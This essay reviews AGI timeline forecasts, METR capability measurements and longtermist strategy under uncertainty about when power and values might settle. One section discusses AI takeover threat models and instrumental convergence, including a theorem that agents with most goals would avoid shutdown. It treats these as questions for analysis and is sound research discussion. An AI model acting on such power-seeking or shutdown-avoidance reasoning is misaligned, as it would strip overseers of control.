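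Some people gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a decade simply because they thought nobody could know. Baumann replied that one could say the same of advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe or the collapse of the financial system. If there were twenty such events, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, there would be an 88 per cent chance of at least one happening within the decade, which seems too high given how rarely such things have happened.

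He gave limited weight to expert opinion. Surveys of machine learning researchers found some support for early dates for AGI, but most of the researchers he met dismissed the idea. Effective altruists who had studied the question tended to take it more seriously, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend years studying it. Investors, who lose money when they are wrong, also seemed to dismiss the possibility.

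### The record since then

Baumann's ten years end in late 2028, so his forecast could still prove correct, but his test has gone against him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the best language models were barely coherent in 2019, that by early 2023 they could answer questions fluently and had more general knowledge than any living person, and that by early 2025 they did better than PhD-level experts on difficult science questions. In 2026 an AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. In February 2026, *Nature* published an article arguing that the best models already counted as AGI.

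This is close to the constant ground-breaking progress that Baumann said he would expect if AGI were near. It is harder to say whether anyone has built a system that can learn many games from one, which was his example, because language models became versatile by training on a very wide range of material, not by transferring what they learned from a single task.

Passing the test makes AGI by 2028 more likely but does not prove that it will arrive. Suppose the starting probability was 2 per cent and such progress was certain if AGI was coming. If the progress had a 20 per cent chance of occurring anyway, seeing it should raise the probability to 9 per cent. If it had only a 5 per cent chance, the probability should rise to 29 per cent. The size of the change is debatable, but it is hard to keep to an estimate of 1–2 per cent while accepting the test. Baumann's forecast is much safer on his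 preferred definition, because machines would have only about two years left to take over half of the world economy.

His argument from smooth trends was weaker than it looked, because a smooth trend can also be very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, it grows about 170,000-fold in eight years without any sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress clearly sped up on several measures from about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. The measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

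A discussion below Baumann's post came closer to the current disagreement. One reader, Matthew, gave AGI at least a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and offered to bet that AI would pass every precisely defined test, including high-school mathematics and writing news reports that could be mistaken for a journalist's. Another, Brian, did not necessarily disagree with these predictions but thought they missed the hardest part, coordinating many skills. He gave corporate executive, which involves planning strategy and dealing with many people, as an example of a job that would require AGI. AI has since done very well on the kind of tests Matthew had in mind, and sceptics now mostly point to the kind of work Brian described.

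### Forecasts at the end of 2026

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance that what he calls "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. Five days earlier METR, a research group that tests AI models, had published new results on their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

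METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate of doubling, an error of that size would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

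Models did worse at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right, as when choosing a new research direction.

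The most detailed recent sceptical case is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with records of how AI companies use their own models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the models could handle tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed constant, real use would lag the forecasts by about five doublings of task length, or some 18 months at METR's doubling rate. But Naam finds that the task length OpenAI's models could handle in real use grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, so the delay may be getting longer.

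OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of the same work. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. They were reliable at some work, such as monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 per cent of the time, but they succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

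Another METR report, published on 5 November, had already led several forecasters to expect AGI much sooner. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Baumann had thought AI could not vastly accelerate progress before it was highly intelligent. A doubling is not vast, but it seems to be more than he expected at this stage.

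People disagree about how much of this acceleration came from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

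Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew the strongest conclusion. They now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 per cent chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of their model had also put the chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's report below 4 per cent. A change this large can be a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it also suggests their next update could be just as large.

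Even people who expect rapid progress found this too confident. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that people are treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small social circle. So Baumann's worry about self-selection still applies, though several of these forecasters now cite measurements that did not exist in 2018.

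Experiments on whether AI can invent better ways of training AI have had less impressive results. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models had failed to match a recent training method invented by people. The better one achieved only 15 per cent of that method's gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR test in which models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster. The best two models managed further improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. This test is hard because the volunteers had found the easier improvements. But it matters a great deal, because forecasts of AGI in 2027 usually assume that AI will soon have good research ideas of its own.

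Ord is much less certain about the date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he estimates when AI will become powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. He published these figures before the November reports. His main reason for the wide interval is that well-informed people continue to disagree, and anyone with a narrow interval would have to think it very unlikely that those who disagree with them see things more clearly.

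Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is one of the better-known defenders of long timelines, and his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. According to *Broad Timelines*, "long timelines" used to mean that AGI would not arrive for at least 30 years, if it came this century at all. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

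### Whether AI would transform the world quickly

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of mental work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people do, its growth will largely determine how fast total research effort grows.

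Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do, and that its output grows 25-fold a year while theirs grows by 5 per cent. Total research then grows by 29 per cent in the first year and more than fivefold in the second. If this is roughly right, AI's small effect on the economy so far is weak evidence about what will happen once it matches human researchers.

Erdil doubts that more mental work would be enough to speed up AI progress greatly, because AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power and data that cannot grow nearly as fast. In 2025 he gave only about a 10 per cent chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster at some point in the following decade without much growth in computing power. He also pointed out that AI loses much of its speed advantage as work becomes more practical. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic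 and about a thousand times faster at translation, but at the time they were less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online.

Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimated that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Sales at the chip maker NVIDIA would reach that figure in seven or eight years if they kept growing at the same percentage rate. But fast growth often slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth rate fell about tenfold. Erdil still thinks AI will probably cause explosive economic growth, but only after it has automated much of the economy and companies can use the proceeds to build more chips. METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence against his view, because he had not expected AI to speed up research much before then.

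Others think AI will spread slowly even after it becomes capable. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* discusses an Anthropic model that completed some tasks of about 16 hours, and argues that such results alone will not persuade companies to hand over important work. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would still lack the experience and relationships needed to run Apple. He thinks acquiring them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, because no number of copies of the AI can learn from a business cycle that has not happened yet.

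In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania regards AI as a normal technology and trusts market indicators more than what people in the industry say. Baumann similarly cited investors as evidence in 2018, but market prices are now harder to read as a dismissal of AI. Investors could be paying high prices for AI companies because they expect a transformation or merely large profits.

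Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology changes over long periods. Their example is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the early 1900s that coal production kept doubling. He concluded that progress in general was accelerating and would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Their argument is less persuasive about when AGI will arrive, since researchers can now measure how well AI does AI research. It is more persuasive about AGI's effects on society, for which there are no measurements yet.

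Slow change after AGI would not weaken the present argument much. Suppose AGI arrives in 20 years and a steady state follows either at once or after another 50 years. With a drift rate of 1 per cent a year, a change made today has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 50 per cent chance of lasting 70. But the longer wait would give people more time to prepare. If their ability to influence the result builds up as in the earlier example, their influence after allowing for drift is 52 per cent of the maximum with the shorter wait and 48 per cent with the longer one. To weaken the argument substantially, people who expect AI to spread slowly therefore need to show that it would take centuries, or that the delay would prevent power and values from settling at all.

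### Whether the result would be stable

Evidence that AGI is near is almost no help in judging whether power and values would settle afterwards. Someone could accept Legg's 65 per cent and also agree with Hanson that competition would keep changing the world for a very long time. None of the forecasts above includes a probability that power and values would settle.

One route to a steady state is for AI systems to take permanent control. People who fear this often point to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Even if he could get away with it, he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI would permanently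 disempower humanity, one has to show both that it would find power useful and that it would care very little about the harm.

Thorstad thinks that neither the usual informal arguments nor the mathematical ones establish this. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, for example, shows that most ways of rearranging what an agent values would lead it to avoid being shut down. Thorstad replies that there are also far more ways to harm an old lady than to help her cross the street, but this does not make him likely to harm her. The risk depends on which values training tends to produce. He asked GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that AI need not interpret its instructions in the crudely literal way described in older thought experiments, but much weaker evidence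 of what a far more capable system would do if it had real power.

Thorstad suggests that such doubts may weaken the case for longtermism, since many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of the century. But if these doubts are correct, a steady state under human control could be more likely. A ruler who wants to stay in power for ever needs AI systems that reliably do what he intends, and these would then be easier to build.

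Suppose someone thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of a permanent AI takeover and another 15 per cent chance that people will use AI to make their own power permanent. Thorstad persuades them to lower the first figure to 3 per cent, a drop of 12 percentage points. If a quarter of those points move to a human-led steady state, the total chance of a near steady state falls only from 30 to 21 per cent.

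### What scepticism changes

The earlier model compares a steady state 50 years away with one 1,000 years away. Suppose a sceptic lowers the probability of the near case from 30 per cent to 2 per cent and assigns the rest to the far case. The table shows expected value as a share of D, the difference in value between a better and a worse steady state.

| Drift rate | Expected value with near case at 30% | Expected value with near case at 2% | Near case's share of expected value |
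|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 18% of D | 1.2% of D | Falls from 99.98% to 99.6% |
| Equal chances of 1% and 0.1% | 36% of D | 20% of D | Falls from 64% to 8% |
| 0.1% a year | 54% of D | 38% of D | Falls from 53% to 5% |

If drift is fast, scepticism makes trying to influence the long run about 15 times less valuable. It gives almost no reason to concentrate on a distant steady state instead, because with drift of 1 per cent a year, the near case contributes more unless its probability is below about 1 in 13,000. If drift is slow, scepticism reduces the total value by only about 30 per cent, but most of the remaining value comes from the far case. The near case would need a probability of about 28 per cent to contribute as much.

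Scepticism therefore affects two decisions differently. The first is whether to work on the long-run future at all. Suppose a project to influence the steady state would do 10 times as much expected good as a health programme if the near case has a probability of 30 per cent. At 2 per cent, and with fast drift, the project would do only two thirds as much good as the health programme. This supports Thorstad's view that doubts about AI make work on poverty and global health more attractive by comparison. But a project that started out 1,000 times better than the health programme would still be about 67 times better.

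Someone who has decided to work on the long run also has to choose which steady state to plan for, and the drift rate can matter more to that choice than the probability of AGI. Two people who both give the near case a 2 per cent chance should plan very differently if one thinks political changes fade at 1 per cent a year and the other thinks they fade at 0.1 per cent. The historical evidence supports something like the faster rate for a few decades but does not justify extending it over 1,000 years, so the middle row is probably the most realistic. In that row, scepticism cuts the total by almost half and moves most of the remaining value to the far case.

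The table also assumes that sceptics expect a steady state later, but some may think that civilisation will never settle. If they give the near case a 2 per cent chance and expect no steady state otherwise, the far case contributes nothing, and expected value at the slower drift rate falls 29-fold, from 54 to 1.9 per cent of D. Doubts about whether any lasting order is possible can therefore weaken the argument far more than doubts about when AGI will arrive.

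### AI in 30 or 40 years would still be near

Baumann's 2018 argument was about the next 10 years, and he later accepted that AI arriving in 30 or 40 years would still be very soon by historical standards. His estimate is compatible with a later arrival. If the chance of AGI were 2 per cent in every decade, it would be about 10 per cent over 50 years and 18 per cent over a century.

Current sceptics are much more open to transformative AI arriving within a century. Erdil's median of 2045 is less than 20 years away, and within 30 years of Baumann's post. Ord's interval implies only a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI takes more than a century. Someone who accepted either forecast could reject every prediction of AGI in 2027 and still expect it within the lifetime of many people alive today.

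A later date also weakens the case less than a lower probability does. At a drift rate of 1 per cent a year, a change made today has a 90 per cent chance of lasting until a steady state 10 years away, and a 67 per cent chance if the steady state is 40 years away. Lowering the probability of a near steady state from 30 to 2 per cent removes over 93 per cent of the near case's value at any drift rate. If AGI has not appeared by 2028, Baumann's forecast will have been right, but this alone would be weak evidence that a steady state is centuries away.

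## How to act when the distance to a steady state is unknown

If a steady state is a thousand years away, the values of the people in power will change many times before it begins. In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, Baumann reaches the "frustrating conclusion" that people alive today may have little influence over the long run. Their actions will have effects, but nobody can predict them well enough to aim for a particular result. He thinks some form of this conclusion is fairly likely to be true.

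Baumann sees three ways people today might still influence the long-run future. A steady state may be near after all. Change may speed up so much that thousands of years' worth of history happens within decades. Or people may be able to bring about changes in values that last until a steady state is reached, even if that takes a long time.

Such values would have to be very persistent. To have even a one in three chance of lasting 1,000 years, a change needs a drift rate of no more than about 0.11 per cent a year, roughly a ninth of the rate that seems reasonable for ordinary political changes in their first decades. A moral advocate would need to find causes whose gains are much harder to reverse than a typical law.

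Faster change does not by itself make a reform more likely to last, because the same upheavals still have to come before the steady state. It does help if the reformers live through the upheavals and keep enough power to repair the damage. Suppose ten upheavals remain before the steady state, and each has a 30 per cent chance of undoing a reform. The reform has about a 3 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the reformers can reverse half of the losses, the chance rises to about 20 per cent.

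### Precautionary reasoning

Baumann gives these ways out extra weight as a precaution, because we can achieve more if one of them is real, though he doesn't claim that any of them is likely.

Doctors sometimes reason in the same way. Suppose a patient is dying of one of two diseases. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is the untreatable one, and a 10 per cent chance that it is the one a safe drug cures. The doctor should give the drug, while still expecting the patient to die. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, since the drug does a lot of good if the patient has the curable disease and no good otherwise.

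The extra good a project would do if a steady state is near should be counted only once. Suppose a steady state has a 10 per cent chance of being near, and a project would do 10 times as much good if it is. The near case then accounts for 53 per cent of the project's expected value. Someone who mistakes that share for the probability that a steady state is near, and multiplies by 10 again, will raise the share to 92 per cent. Baumann (2020), in *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, warns against confusing wagers with actual probabilities and recommends only moderate adjustments.

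The doctor's drug also costs almost nothing, whereas work on the long run uses time and money that could help people now. If the frustrating conclusion is true, a donor who acts as though it were false gives up a chance to prevent malaria. Precautionary reasoning is therefore more persuasive to someone choosing between long-run projects than to someone deciding whether to work on the long run at all.

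Baumann admits that his argument may look like Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics reply that anyone who accepts such arguments would have to give their wallet to a stranger who promised a large enough miracle in return. Baumann agrees there are good reasons not to put much weight on such wagers, but thinks his three possibilities are not too far-fetched.

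One person's work may have only a tiny chance of making the difference, even though the chance that a steady state is near is not tiny. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a steady state is near and that, if it is, a thousand people could together raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Together they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference. Each person's share of that is one in a million, and voters in large elections act on similar odds. Someone who refuses to act on one-in-a-million chances would have to advise all thousand people against taking part, even if their joint effort was clearly worthwhile.

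But voters usually know which candidate they prefer. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million effect on the distant future, so people could easily mistake a small chance of doing harm for a small chance of doing good. The risk of this mistake seems a better objection than the low probability itself.

Precautionary reasoning also becomes more Pascalian with each added assumption. For example, Baumann uses it to assume that the steady state will be technologically mature, because powerful technology would let people do far more good or harm. If a project depends on a steady state being near (10 per cent), on outsiders being able to influence it (20 per cent) and on technological maturity (50 per cent), the chance that all three hold is 1 per cent. Five more assumptions at 20 per cent each would reduce that chance to about three in a million. A simple check is to ignore every scenario with a probability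 below, say, 1 in 1,000 and see whether the plan still makes sense.

### Investing for later

Someone who thinks a steady state is far away could also save their resources for people who live closer to it. MacAskill bases his case for saving on a model by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, the good someone does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly returns to spending diminish, and how influential that time is.

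Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes a fund that started with $1 million and is meant to invest for the long-term future. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, to about $17 billion. The world economy would grow too, but if the return is one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the economy would still rise about sevenfold.

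The sevenfold figure seems the better guide for anyone hoping to shape a steady state, because they will compete with other people who are also spending money to influence governments and companies. The larger figure matters more for buying things whose price does not rise with incomes.

MacAskill also gives an example of how better opportunities can justify waiting. Suppose a unit of resources can do 1 unit of good today. Someone later has a 50 per cent chance of finding a way to do 2 units with it, and otherwise can do only 0.5. The expected good from waiting is 1.25 units, so it is better to pass the resources on. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected good falls to 0.65 units, and it is better to spend now.

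If a steady state is near, spending now can be better than waiting. Once power and values have settled, the money may have nothing left to influence. It might still buy something at the last moment, for instance if star systems were sold to the highest bidder, but a fund that arrives a year too late could be useless for this purpose, whatever its size. The table assumes that a steady state has the same chance of starting each year and that the fund is worthless afterwards.

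| Yearly chance of a steady state | Chance that it has not begun after 200 years | Expected useful share of the economy, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 87% | 6.4 times |
| 0.5% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 13% | 1.0 times |
| 2% | 2% | 0.13 times |

Waiting looks much better than spending now in the top row, which uses the highest constant rate of risk consistent with Baumann's guess about the next 1,000 years. At 1 per cent a year, the risk cancels the extra return. At 2 per cent, someone who waits 200 years can expect about an eighth of the influence they would have by spending now.

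A funder can also spend gradually. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from the standard problem of someone who spends a fixed budget over time. The best fraction to spend each year is

α = (iγ − i + δ) / γ,

where i is the return on investment, γ measures how quickly the benefits of extra spending diminish, and δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future. MacAskill explains that the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in belongs in δ. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to α = δ. A funder who discounts the future only because of this risk should then spend 0.07 per cent of the fund each year if that is the yearly risk, and 10 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent, whatever the return on investment.

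If returns diminish more slowly, the model can have no best plan. This happens when δ is no higher than i(1 − γ), because waiting a little longer is then always better. With a 5 per cent return and γ at 0.8, the condition is met if the yearly risk is 1 per cent or less. MacAskill doesn't think altruists should wait for ever, because he expects the growth of moral and scientific knowledge to slow eventually, and because every generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

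Trammell mainly studies what happens when several people fund the same cause. In the simplest cases, the less patient funders pay for everything at first and the more patient ones pay for everything later. Since the risk of a steady state counts towards δ, two funders with the same values but different estimates of that risk should behave much like a patient and an impatient funder. Someone who thinks a steady state is probably distant, and sees others spending heavily on the possibility that it is near, may do more good by saving. Trammell finds that laws requiring charitable funds to spend a minimum each year could greatly reduce the good such a person can do. If impatient funders control nearly all the money for a cause, such a law would be almost as bad for a patient funder as having their whole fund confiscated.

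There is also a Pascalian argument for investing. MacAskill suggests in a footnote that even a very small chance of keeping a fund for longer than 1,000 years could have great expected value, because the fund might come to own a significant fraction of the world's wealth. Suppose a fund's share of the economy grows by 1 per cent a year, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that someone seizes or wastes the fund. It has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 2,000 years, but its expected share at that point would be about 19,000 times its present one. People who reject arguments for acting now because they rely on tiny probabilities should also reject this argument for waiting.

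Recruiting other altruists is an investment too, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates it would be 7 to 87 times as large after twenty years, while money earning 5 per cent a year would not quite triple. But a movement can also lose members or, unlike money, change its aims.

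### Work that depends on the distance

The usual longtermist argument concerns a small set of risks. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) ask how far it extends to other work, including saving for later and improving moral values and institutions. The answer depends partly on how long these projects take and how soon civilisation will reach a steady state.

Direct work on the transition includes making advanced AI systems safe and writing rules for whoever builds them. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare how much such work could achieve if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against an AI takeover, the value is

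reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent better if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. A very early date makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. They also rate 2035 as 55 to 90 per cent better than 2045, mostly because authoritarian governments could have more influence by then. Someone would need to reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the 2035 case. They think that experienced researchers who can start immediately could probably achieve this larger reduction, but that funders probably couldn't, because it takes time to spend large sums well. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

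If a steady state is centuries away, rules written for today's AI companies will probably be obsolete long before it begins. Some of the effort would still be useful, because people who come together to work on an urgent problem can later work on others.

Moral advocacy usually takes a long time. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage spent decades building influence before they could change society. If a steady state is ten years away, a campaign to change the public's values will probably come too late. Advocates could instead try to persuade the few people about to make a lasting decision. For example, MacAskill thinks there are few space law experts, and that few of them have considered how quickly advanced AI might make it possible to settle other star systems.

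Advocates could also try to influence the values of AI systems. MacAskill would like these systems to have good ways of working out what is right, not just a fixed list of moral beliefs. Such a system might correct itself even if its methods were slightly wrong, whereas one given slightly wrong beliefs would be more likely to protect them. But he doubts companies will choose this, since they want predictable, uncontroversial products. An AI that revises its own moral views could also be harder for people to control.

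Research and institution-building are also slow, but can have large effects if there is enough time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord reckons this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

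Unfinished research may still be useful if AI becomes able to do research. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could ask AI systems to continue an incomplete research programme. Without such a programme, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Handing over a programme helps only if people can trust the AI systems and still have time to use the results. A half-built institution is harder to hand over, since its value often lies in relationships and public trust.

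### Keeping options open

One can also try to stop anyone from settling the most important questions too early. MacAskill's proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* include preventing dictatorships, delaying claims to resources in space, slowing the development of AI, and making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. He warns that he has not examined them in depth and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

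A temporary commitment expires unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, which happens to be the half-life of national constitutions, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the new agreements came into force four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because they knew the first terms were temporary.

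MacAskill thinks expiry dates especially suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer well, such as what rights AI systems should have, who should own resources in space, and who should govern a project to build AGI. He also suggests that a law could expire after computers have performed a certain number of calculations. This could matter if AI brought centuries of change in a few years, because a law with a 20-year limit might outlast the period in which people could still change course.

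Temporary commitments do little harm if a steady state is distant, because most laws will change anyway, but they are riskier if it is near. Suppose a law limits a leader's power over military AI, and legislators have a 90 per cent chance of renewing it each time it expires. Each time, the leader has a 10 per cent chance of escaping the limit, perhaps for good. It would be safer to put expiry dates on grants of power than on restrictions. Even then, someone must be strong enough to make the holder give the power back.

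Slowing AI could give people more time to prepare. This would help most if a steady state were close, which is also when there would be least time to arrange a delay. In the earlier model, with drift at 1 per cent a year and preparation building up over about 20 years, delaying a steady state from 2 to 5 years away raises people's influence from 9 to 21 per cent of its maximum. Delaying it from 50 to 53 years away slightly reduces their influence.

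MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would probably want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, since such rapid change could threaten their positions. They might limit how many power stations or chips each country adds every year, which would be easier to check than limits on software. Each could respond if the other cheated, so both would have a reason to keep the agreement. It might be easier to slow down if one country or group of countries had a large lead, but MacAskill recognises that this could leave a single extremely powerful government in charge. The slowdown could then help to remove options it was meant to preserve.

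Adding small clauses to treaties is a less demanding option. A new space treaty, for example, could ban travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now. If interstellar travel is centuries away, the clause may be forgotten or repealed, but little will have been lost.

### Planning for a range of dates

Few people know enough to plan for one particular date. Ord, whose forecast for transformative AI covers a very wide range, warns against choosing whichever plausible date is most convenient. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year should not carry on as normal just because it probably won't. Ord also warns against waiting until the uncertainty is resolved, because only the crudest responses may be left by then.

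Ord recommends hedging, which here means preparing somewhat more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more of this. But people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date. He would like them to start more projects that need at least five years to produce results.

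Ord's example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI coming first. Plans for later dates should also depend less on who holds office or leads the AI industry today. Ord's calculation is about AI, not a steady state, which could come much later. In that case the book might still have an effect after AI had transformed the world, but that effect would be harder to predict.

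The 80 per cent figure leaves out how much someone could achieve by working sooner. The blogger tlevin shows how much this can matter in a post on Multiplier. Suppose a two-year master's degree, starting in 2027, would make someone 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036. Suppose also that 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI will happen before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, and 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036. Going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better.

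Now suppose work before 2029 is three times as effective, because fewer people are doing it and it is easier to see which companies and officials matter. Going straight to work then scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree still scores 63. tlevin says the multiplier could be completely wrong. MacAskill and Taylor point out that later workers may have more resources and understand the problem better, which could cancel much of the advantage of starting early. Anyone who chooses an urgent project for this reason should check that it would still be best with a smaller multiplier.

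### Two projects compared

A donor might have to choose between two projects that would have equally large effects at full strength. The first is a campaign to put expiry dates into the rules for building AGI. It has its full effect immediately, but it depends on today's institutions and its effect fades by 3 per cent a year. The second is a new field of research into how societies can make good irreversible decisions. It has no effect for 15 years, then has its full effect, which fades by 0.5 per cent a year.

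The table gives two possible sets of probabilities for T, the number of years until the steady state, and how much of each project's effect would remain when the steady state began. All the figures are illustrative.

| T | Campaign's remaining effect | Research field's remaining effect | Probability if a steady state is probably near | Probability if it is probably far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 74% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
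| 30 years | 41% | 93% | 30% | 15% |
| 100 years | 5% | 65% | 15% | 30% |
| 500 years | Almost 0% | 9% | 5% | 50% |

The campaign keeps an expected 50 per cent of its full effect under the near probabilities, but only 11 per cent under the far ones. The research field keeps an expected 38 per cent under both, because it loses all of its effect if the steady state comes in 10 years and most of it if the steady state comes in 500, and these losses happen to balance.

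A donor who is unsure which probabilities are right should average the results. If they find the two sets equally plausible, the campaign scores 31 per cent and the research field 38 per cent. The campaign becomes the better choice only if they are more than about 69 per cent confident in the near probabilities.

Donors can split their money between the campaign and the research. If quadrupling a project's budget only doubles its effect, a donor who is evenly divided does best by giving about 39 per cent to the campaign and 61 per cent to the research. The campaign's share rises to 63 per cent with the near probabilities and falls to 8 per cent with the far ones.

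The comparison also assumes that the research is useless if the steady state arrives in 10 years. The research might still achieve something if AI researchers could take over the unfinished work in time. Under the near probabilities, it would need only about a quarter of its full effect in the 10-year case to match the campaign.
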